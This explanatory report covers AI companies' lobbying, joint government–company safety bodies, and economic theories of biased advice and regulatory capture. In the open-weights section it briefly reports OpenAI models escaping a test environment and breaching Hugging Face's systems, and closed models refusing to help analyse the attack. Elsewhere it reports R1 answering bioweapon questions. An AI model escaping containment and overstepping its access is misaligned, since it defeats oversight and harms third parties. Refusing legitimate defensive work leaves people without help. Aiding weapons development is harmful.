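# How AI companies lobby governments on AI's importance and safety, and how joint government–company safety bodies are formed

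## Who lobbies on AI safety, and what a joint safety body is

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) lobby governments about how much the technology matters, how dangerous it is, and which rules, if any, should govern it. They also work with governments on safety by signing public pledges, giving unreleased models to government testers and helping to set up shared organisations. Lobbying and this safety work overlap in practice, because a company that helps officials design a safety test also influences any later rule that relies on the test. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies can afford to build.

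Over 500 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost double the number in 2023, according to a Financial Times count reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). A year later, the main subjects of lobbying were the release of new models, data centres, and whether developers may publish their models' parameters, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told the Financial Times that no single approach covers AI because it is at once an export-controlled product, an infrastructure project, a defence purchase and a liability question.

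### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying is a direct attempt to influence officials' decisions through meetings, drafts, submissions or hired advocates. American disclosure law covers somewhat less. The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official, on a client's behalf, about a bill, a regulation, an executive order, a federal contract or an appointment that needs Senate confirmation. The definition excludes speeches, published articles, testimony to a committee, comments filed in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A person counts as a "lobbyist" only if they make more than one contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months.

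OpenAI's activity in one week of June 2026 shows how much this definition leaves out. On 2 June the company, which makes ChatGPT, published a plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Altman's meetings were probably lobbying contacts if they touched on legislation, though publishing the plan was not. Even so, a chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on such work is not a lobbyist under the Act.

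The companies' disclosure filings still give a fair picture of their routine lobbying. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments and the Small Business Administration, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI raised cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law when competitors exchange information.

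Some official definitions are much wider. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) includes attempts to sway the media, the general public and elections in "lobbying and influence activities". That makes sense for a disclosure rule, because money can move from one channel to another, but it is too coarse for explaining how companies operate.

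Election spending differs from lobbying in that it tries to influence who holds office rather than what an official decides. In the United States, it is done mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat candidates. They may not coordinate with candidates or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains, give them money directly. Advertising that promotes a policy to the public is public relations, which is separate from both lobbying and election spending. In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future set out to defeat a New York legislator, while its affiliate Build American AI announced advertisements for a single federal rule on AI, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

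A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by companies to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The main recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" has been the US executive branch's official term for AI in general since that day. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions similar pledges that President Biden brokered in 2023. A pledge is not itself lobbying, but it may have the same effect if it leads officials to think a law is less urgent.

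### What the companies sell, and what they want

Much of the disagreement between companies is about weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers pay for access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines, usually without the training data, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* explains. How a company makes money helps predict which kind it defends, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). It also predicts companies' positions on other safety rules fairly well, with some exceptions.

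**Developers of closed models.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep private. They can accept extensive testing if the rules are uniform and release dates are predictable. For example, OpenAI's June plan would require the most capable models to go through a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, not block the release. If they missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Federal law would override, or preempt, state laws on the same risks. OpenAI did propose real burdens for itself, including yearly outside audits and mandatory incident reports. It also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, a condition that a large laboratory with existing testing agreements would meet more easily than a small one.

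**Developers that release weights** include Meta, which became the best-known American one through its Llama models, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A developer cannot recall weights once they are out, so rules that require it to monitor a model's users or switch the model off are hardest for this group to follow. In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. The Chinese developers had a more immediate concern, because the US administration was then considering sanctions on them over alleged theft of American technology, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft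 and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. Both sides could cite an incident that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios reported that closed commercial models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, and it turned to open ones. This is decent evidence that defenders sometimes need open models, but it does not settle Amodei's point about what happens when attackers can download a model as capable as the ones that escaped.

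**Chip makers.** Nvidia sells the processors on which most AI runs, so it gains from every additional model and customer, including customers in China. In 2025 it led lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips before a company could export them to China. With the White House's backing, Nvidia got the measure removed from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

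**Cloud providers.** Microsoft and Amazon buy enormous quantities of Nvidia's chips to rent out computing power. Unlike Nvidia, they supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Microsoft stated its support publicly; Amazon told Senate staff privately, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia?*.

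**Investors.** Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, owns stakes in many young companies, whose fixed costs of complying with a rule are high relative to their income. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the firm first registered to lobby that year. It later became a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose first target was the legislator Alex Bores. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would require AI firms to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents.

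**Trade associations** let firms too small to keep their own lobbyists act together, sometimes against the largest companies. On 22 July 2026, over 200 startups wrote to the US commerce secretary and the president's science adviser under the name Little Tech Association. They argued that a ban on foreign AI models would weaken American startups and give the largest AI companies a monopoly, The Indian Express reported. American users of Chinese models shared the Chinese laboratories' interest in avoiding a ban.

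Some companies do not fit this pattern neatly. Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter within days of its publication, although both mostly sell closed models. The letter committed them to very little, and both had reasons to avoid looking as if they were trying to shut others out. Google is also hard to classify because it designs chips and rents out computing power as well as building models. Anthropic is a hard case because it competes with Chinese laboratories and would profit from the restriction on chip sales that Amodei wants. He has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", The Business Times reported in *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority over AI chip exports*. He may also be right about the danger, and knowing his interest does not help much in judging that.

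### What governments lack

Officials are at a disadvantage in judging such claims because nobody outside a company can examine its model before release unless the company agrees. In August 2026, leading AI companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework under which developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not publish the framework. Hiring independent evaluators does not solve the problem, because companies can limit the evaluators' access too.

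Money and staff are also short, at least in the United States. The Commerce Department's testing body, which has changed its name twice since 2023 and is called the US centre here, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In its plan, OpenAI asks Congress to give the centre faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing systems powerful enough to test frontier models.

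OpenAI has some interest in describing the government as unready, because under its plan compulsory testing would begin only once the centre had the expertise to do it. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who has less at stake, also says that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the laboratories' safeguards. His abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

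Governments have things that AI companies want. OpenAI concedes that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments can also block a product. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to disable its two best models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at officials' request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. After an episode like that, a standing arrangement with known procedures looks attractive even to a company that would prefer no regulator.

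### Kinds of joint safety body

A joint safety body is a lasting organisation or arrangement in which companies and a government share safety work, information or decisions. A written pledge barely qualifies, and a company forum qualifies only if it deals regularly with officials.

| Kind | Example | Who pays | Who decides | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written pledge | The Accord | Each company, for its own controls and auditors | Each company | No legal penalty |
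| State testing centre with company agreements | The US centre; Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Taxpayers | Officials run the tests; companies choose what to hand over and when to release | Confidentiality terms, but no power to block a release |
| Company forum | Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies launched in 2023 | Member companies | Member companies | Only the members' own rules |
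| Information-sharing group | Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, for banks | Mainly members | Members choose what to report | Rules on handling information, but no safety standard |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for US stockbrokers | Member firms | Its board, under a public regulator | Yes: fines and expulsion |

Only the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, can punish a company for unsafe conduct. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering one for AI that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

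### Chronology

- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- **Summer 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- **November 2023:** A summit in Britain produces the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, with 28 signatories by MeriTalk's count.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
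- **December 2025:** Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill.
- **February 2026:** A summit in New Delhi ends with a declaration on AI that endorses "industry-led voluntary measures".
- **June 2026:** President Trump orders officials to create a voluntary review of frontier models before release.
- **June 2026:** US export controls lead Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily.
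- **4 August 2026:** Leading AI companies agree to the White House's unpublished review framework.
- **29 September 2026:** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord.
- **3 December 2026:** Senator Tim Scott clears three bills on chip exports for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

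## Why officials listen to companies they know to be biased

Officials usually know less about a new AI model than the company that built it. If they ignored the company because it has a financial stake in their decision, they would mostly be guessing. Economists use the term "informational lobbying" for influencing officials by telling them things they cannot easily find out for themselves. *Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) assumes a policymaker who fully understands that an interest group has reasons to misreport or conceal what it knows. Such a policymaker may still listen, because a biased adviser's statements can carry some information, and in simple cases it is possible to calculate how much.

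### Advice that nobody can check

The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser who knows the facts sends a message to a decision-maker who does not, and the decision affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because messages cost nothing and nobody can verify them.

Suppose the risk from an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the firm knows it. The government chooses how strict to be, also between 0 and 1, and wants strictness to equal the risk. The firm wants strictness to be lower than the risk by b, the size of its bias. If b is 0.1 and the risk is 0.6, the government wants 0.6 and the firm wants 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wanted. When the risk is high, a very lax rule is bad for the firm too, perhaps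 because an accident would ruin its market.

The firm cannot credibly report the exact risk. If the government believed every report, a firm with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The government would anticipate this and add 0.1 to each report, the firm would then subtract 0.2 from the true risk, and so on without end.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose that the firm says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff, c. On hearing "below", the government's best choice is the middle of the range from 0 to c, which is c/2. On hearing "above", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the firm to have no reason to lie, a firm whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred strictness, c − b, must therefore lie halfway between the government's two choices:

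c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

Solving this gives c = 1/2 + 2b, which is 0.7 when b is 0.1. The government then chooses 0.35 or 0.85. A firm with a risk of 0.7 would like 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. Firms with lower risks prefer 0.35 and firms with higher risks prefer 0.85, so no firm gains by lying. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky (2024) derives the corresponding rule for an adviser who wants the decision to be too high instead of too low.

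The firm's advice removes more than 60% of the government's expected squared error, even though everyone knows the firm is biased. With no information, the government would choose 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With the firm's two possible messages, the error falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031.

How much the government learns depends on the firm's bias, b. If b is 0.05, the firm can credibly use three messages, with cutoffs at about 0.53 and 0.87, and the error falls to 0.016. If b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so no "above" message is left and the government learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that messages convey ranges in this way under much more general assumptions, and that under some further conditions the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in part of the original proof,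 and the theorem still holds.

"Above 0.7" is the more informative message because it narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while "below 0.7" leaves a range more than twice as wide. A warning from a firm that wants lenient rules therefore deserves more attention than a reassurance from the same firm. The firm also loses when officials don't believe it. In Wolitzky's version, the adviser's expected loss is the decision-maker's loss plus b², so before learning the facts, the adviser, like the decision-maker, wants communication to be as precise as possible. A company therefore has some reason to spend money on being believed.

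These results show the most that a biased firm's talk can achieve. There is always another equilibrium in which the firm's messages carry no information and the government ignores them. The calculation assumes that officials know the firm's bias, b, which is a strong assumption for a young industry, and that the only question is how strict to be.

Even a firm that always wants the same thing can say something useful when there is more than one question to answer. Wolitzky gives an example, based on work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. A buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods, but the seller can credibly say which one is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, officials might learn something by asking an AI company which of two dangers is worse, as long as regulating either would cost the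 company about the same. Otherwise, the company is likely to name the one that would be cheaper for it to have regulated.

### Opponents, expense and proof

An official who knows an adviser is biased can consult a second one. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

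So it matters whether companies disagree about the question officials are asking. Nvidia and Microsoft took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act, a failed bill on chip exports, and officials could learn from hearing both. OpenAI and Meta differ over open-weight models, but both would lose from a government power to block releases, so officials would learn little about that question from hearing the second company. Critics of the industry are biased in the other direction, which helps, but they seldom know what the companies know, so the result for two fully informed experts does not fully apply to them.

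A message can also be credible because it is expensive to send. This matters most when a firm wants the same decision whatever the facts are, because officials then learn nothing from its free statements about that decision. Potters and van Winden show that lobbying can inform officials in this setting only if it costs the group something and the group's preferences point in what they call the "right direction".

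Suppose that a lenient rule is worth $5 million to a firm with a safe model but only $2 million to a firm with a dangerous one, because accidents would cost it the other $3 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $3 million, only the firm with the safe model will run it. Officials can therefore infer from the campaign that the model is safe, regardless of its content. This is roughly why Potters and van Winden conclude that the policymaker responds to the group's characteristics rather than the content of its message. However, Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, found an additional equilibrium in which lobbying reveals only part of the truth.

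If the two values are swapped, the firm with the dangerous model has more to gain from leniency, because a strict rule would keep its product off the market. Officials would then rightly treat an expensive campaign as evidence of danger, so the firm would have no reason to pay for one. For rules about testing AI models before release, this second case seems at least as plausible as the first. Heavy spending by a company is therefore a poor reason to believe that its models are safe.

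A second family of models covers claims that officials can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces it to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 each studied advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose each firm wants the laxest rule it can get and can prove its true level of risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. If officials assumed that silent firms had an average risk of 0.5, every firm below 0.5 would come forward with proof. Officials would then know that the remaining firms were above 0.5 and would assume an average of 0.75. Firms between 0.5 and 0.75 would then come forward too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until officials assume that any silent firm poses the maximum risk.

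This result is attractive to anyone designing a testing regime, but it holds only if the test measures the right thing, officials will impose the strictest treatment on a company that stays silent, and they are sure that the company has the evidence. If an honest company might not know how dangerous its model is, officials can't tell why a company is silent, and one with bad results can conceal them by saying nothing. Government testing of AI models, which depends on what companies agree to hand over, meets these conditions only in part.

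Officials can also find things out for themselves. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models politicians who weigh the effort of doing so against the convenience of relying on a lobbyist. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's message may become less informative once the decision-maker has some private information, even though a better-informed official might seem harder to fool. Technical staff can still be worth hiring, but their knowledge may partly replace what companies would have told the government, and so add less than it first appears to.

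### Lobbying as free labour

All of these models assume that lobbying changes what officials believe. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the fact that lobbyists in Washington spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their aim is to change minds.

The theory that lobbyists buy votes with donations explains lobbying no better. Donors also favour their existing allies, and the sums are surprisingly small. Hall and Deardorff cite one careful study of farm legislation in which farm groups' committees raised their contributions by only $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 one. Legislators also spend time with research institutes and campaign groups that have no donations to offer.

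Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues but has few staff and little time. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply analysis, draft amendments, speeches and a count of likely votes. This help lets the legislator get more done without changing their opinions.

How much a lobbyist's help increases a legislator's work on AI depends on the kind of help. If a lobbyist writes a speech on AI that the legislator had already decided to give, the office saves several hours of staff time but may well spend most of them on farming or health care. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, which recipients get only if they put in resources of their own. A lobbyist's good idea for an amendment is useful only if an aide drops other work to develop it. The legislator then does more on AI and often less on something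 else.

This theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee leaders and others who can get a lot done with the same help. They should avoid opponents completely, since lobbying cannot take away an opponent's staff time, and they should rarely lobby the undecided.

This account fits AI policy quite well, because the subject is technical and few legislators employ anyone who understands it. It also raises a different concern, that a company could have a large influence without misleading anybody if legislators who share its goals have the resources to act on them and legislators with other goals do not. But Hall and Deardorff were writing about Congress, where legislators choose their own causes. Persuasion probably matters more with a civil servant who has a duty to evaluate a model, because they have less freedom to pick a side. Hall and Deardorff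 present the subsidy as a complement to theories of persuasion and exchange.

### When the rules end up serving the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads policy to serve the regulated industry against the public interest. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler. In his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", he claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, and he treated rules that really hurt an industry as exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

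Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He argued that cash is often the least attractive, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. This was how he explained American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A direct payment of half that would have been worth as much to the industry, but every new refinery would have received money too.

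His best-known evidence concerned trucks, which were taking business from the railroads by 1930. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across 48 states, weight limits were looser where farms had more trucks and where railroad journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Limits were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect if governments simply wanted to protect their roads. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The trucking evidence seems a fair example, since it shows that industries influenced the rules but not that they control regulation in general.

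In the advice model, officials have too little information, and reading it takes them no effort. The legal scholar Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American agencies receive too much. Neither Congress nor the courts require participants to filter what they submit, and participants have incentives to send more. In a shorter version published in 2011, Wagner adds that legal doctrines meant to make decisions transparent can reward participants for overwhelming an agency with complex material. As the details accumulate, only well-informed insiders can still follow the decision. A company could gain control this way even if everything it submitted were true. Frontier AI seems vulnerable to this because few people outside the companies can read a long technical safety report critically.

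### How a company can profit from a strict rule

The railroads in Stigler's example wanted strict rules for other businesses. A company can also gain from a strict rule that applies to itself if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose several developers sell the same service for $10, and a new testing rule adds $1 per sale to the largest developer's costs and $3 to everyone else's. If the smaller developers set the market price and must cover their costs, the price rises to $13. The largest developer then earns $2 more per sale than before, though it loses some customers because of the higher price. Its gain is larger if some rivals leave the market. Unequal costs like these are common because small companies spread the fixed costs of compliance over fewer sales.

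Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples, from the economist Sam Peltzman, of regulation that favors large companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective, as American rules require, is expensive, and established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed costs that led many smaller banks to close. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm. A rule can protect the public while also protecting large companies from competition.

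In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the largest technology companies to shape laws written specifically for AI, because a bad law would benefit a few well-organised companies while its harms would be spread over everyone else. Dickinson criticises such laws in general, and bases this prediction mostly on theory and the history of older technologies.

The advice model is also more complicated when a company could profit from strict rules. If the company wants rules 0.1 stricter than the government does, the cutoff moves from 0.7 to 0.3. "The risk is high" then means only that the risk is above 0.3, and the government should respond with 0.65 instead of 0.85. The same warning deserves much less weight from a company that would gain from a strict rule than from one that would lose. When an AI company describes the dangers of its own product, officials often cannot tell which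 kind of company it is. The company may not be sure either, because the answer depends on details of a rule that nobody has written yet.

### What would count as proof

A large company's support for a rule does not prove that the company has captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against treating a plausible case of capture as a proven one. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because, he said, it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it is evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected the commission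 to do.

They make a similar objection to research on workplace safety. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but the limits could also have lasted because the American political system makes any policy hard to change, or because the public supported them.

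A company's support for an AI licensing law is weak evidence of regulatory capture on its own, because a safety-minded company would support a good law and a cynical one might support the same law to burden its rivals. To show capture, a critic would need to identify a rule that would have served the public better, then show that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour and that the industry's actions caused the departure. Identifying the better rule is especially hard in AI, where experts disagree about how large the risks are. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that even with good evidence, there is no accepted standard for how much bias counts as capture.

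The theories do make different predictions about things that researchers can observe:

| Theory | Whom a company approaches | What should change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable advice | Officials whose interests are fairly close to its own | Their beliefs about the facts, and then their decisions |
| Costly signals | Whoever makes the decision | Decisions respond to the visible expense, even if the arguments stay the same |
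| Subsidy | Its strongest and most effective allies | How much the allies do, but not what they think |
| Information capture | The agency staff who handle the rule | Outsiders give up, and the staff rely more on insiders |
| Raising rivals' costs | Whoever can write or enforce the rule | Rivals' costs rise by more than the company's own |

Evidence that companies lobby their allies does little by itself to distinguish persuasion from subsidy, because legislators also have more reason to believe unverifiable advice from companies whose interests are close to their own. Evidence on undecided legislators is more useful, because companies should lobby them the most in the persuasion models that Hall and Deardorff criticise, and hardly at all in the subsidy theory. It would also help to know whether a legislator changed position after meeting a company or only became more active.

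*Lobbying and Political Influence in Britain* tests a model of informative lobbying on 35 proposals that British governments made between 2001 and 2007. The results suggest that policymakers acted mainly to avoid damaging policy mistakes, which gave lobbyists good reason to advise accurately or stay away. This is encouraging, but a government usually finds out fairly soon whether an ordinary policy has failed, and it might not find out in time whether a policy meant to prevent a rare AI disaster has failed. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studied requests to suspend American tariffs from 1999 to 2006 and measured firms' verbal messages separately from their lobbying spending. A similar study of AI bills could show whether companies' arguments have an effect beyond that of their spending.

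Giving members of Congress many more technical aides would be another test. If the subsidy theory is right, members would depend less on company lobbyists for drafting and analysis, even if they still agreed with them. If companies' influence instead comes from facts that only the companies have, new aides would make little difference until the aides also had access to the models.

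## The arguments companies make about AI's importance and dangers

AI companies mostly use five arguments with governments: AI will transform the economy and national power, advanced models could do great harm, a rival country will win if rules slow the industry, differing state laws are unworkable, and outsiders don't understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Companies with opposing interests often use the same argument to ask for different things, so it helps to check whether each request follows from the reasons given for it.

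AI companies made many of their clearest statements in March 2025, when the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy collected comments for a national AI Action Plan. By then the new administration had made beating China a priority and was undoing earlier safety policies, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). This probably affected which arguments the companies stressed.

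### AI will transform the economy and national power

AI companies argue that AI will soon do much of the intellectual work people do now, and that whichever country leads in it will be richer and stronger. They conclude that the government should help them build and sell more of it.

In its Action Plan submission, Anthropic (2025) forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. Anthropic asked for 50 more gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, when it estimated that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts. It also asked the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add suitable AI systems.

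AI's importance alone does not justify Anthropic's requests for government help with energy and for wider federal use of AI. If AI is so valuable, investors should be willing to pay for the electricity. A better reason for government help with energy is that permits and grid connections take too long, and most of Anthropic's detailed energy proposals aim to speed these up. The request for wider federal use needs evidence that AI would do the agencies' tasks better or more cheaply, which a forecast about future systems does not provide. Anthropic also sells the systems that agencies would be buying.

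OpenAI (2025) made the economic case more mathematically, telling the White House that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. With logarithms to base 10, each additional unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources. Building ever larger models remains worthwhile only if their value also grows about tenfold with each unit. OpenAI said this value grows even faster, calling it "super-exponential". It described the laws that predict gains in intelligence as "incredibly precise", but said only that it believed the claim about value, on which the case for public support depends.

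### Advanced models could cause great harm

Some AI companies argue that somebody should test the most capable models before release. They reason that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, punishing its developer after the harm is done may be too late.

Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, called regulation of AI "essential" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which he gave to a subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. Under his proposal, companies would have these models tested internally and externally before release and would publish the results. A broad range of experts would help write and update the standards, and governments would cooperate internationally on licensing.

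Licensing follows fairly well from the premises, because refusing a licence is the most direct way to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it only works if examiners can recognise such a model. The capability threshold would exempt small developers at first, which weakens the suspicion that Altman was trying to burden them. However, it would start to apply to a challenger just as it became a serious competitor. Under registration, the other option Altman offered, the government might learn only who was building what.

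By 2025, Anthropic had more specific evidence from its own tests, which had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development. Voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes supported the finding. Anthropic also tested R1, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous capabilities. The result for Claude deserves more weight, since Anthropic had a clear reason to find fault with a competitor.

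Anthropic asked the administration to keep the US centre, develop tests for national security risks, and give the testers classified computing facilities. It added that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks. This order is sensible because the government cannot judge the evidence until it has people who can produce and interpret it. But Anthropic did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so a government could delay compulsory testing indefinitely.

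### A rival country will win if rules slow us down

The argument about China has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain large economic and military advantages.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows American companies more than Chinese ones.
4. Therefore, the United States should remove rules that slow its companies.

OpenAI's 2025 submission warned that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and that China would benefit from state laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted Washington to override some of those laws and to protect companies' ability to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers were unlikely to respect copyright anyway. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave America's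 AI efforts "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025).

Other companies also wanted American leadership in AI but asked for different policies. Meta said that restricting open models would let authoritarian regimes fill the gap, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It asked the government not to restrict open models and to have federal agencies use them wherever possible. Google said the right policies would secure America's position as "an AI powerhouse". Its requests included overriding state AI laws and adopting "balanced" export controls, according to Axios.

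OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to sort countries into tiers for buying advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to put more countries in the top tier and remove limits on how much computing power they could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. The rule let middle-tier buyers order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic proposed lowering that number to prevent smuggling. It also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China.

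Companies can use the same fear of China to argue for looser or tighter rules, so that fear does little to show which rules are right. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek became well known. This suggests that they wanted the policies before they had this argument for them, though the argument could still be right.

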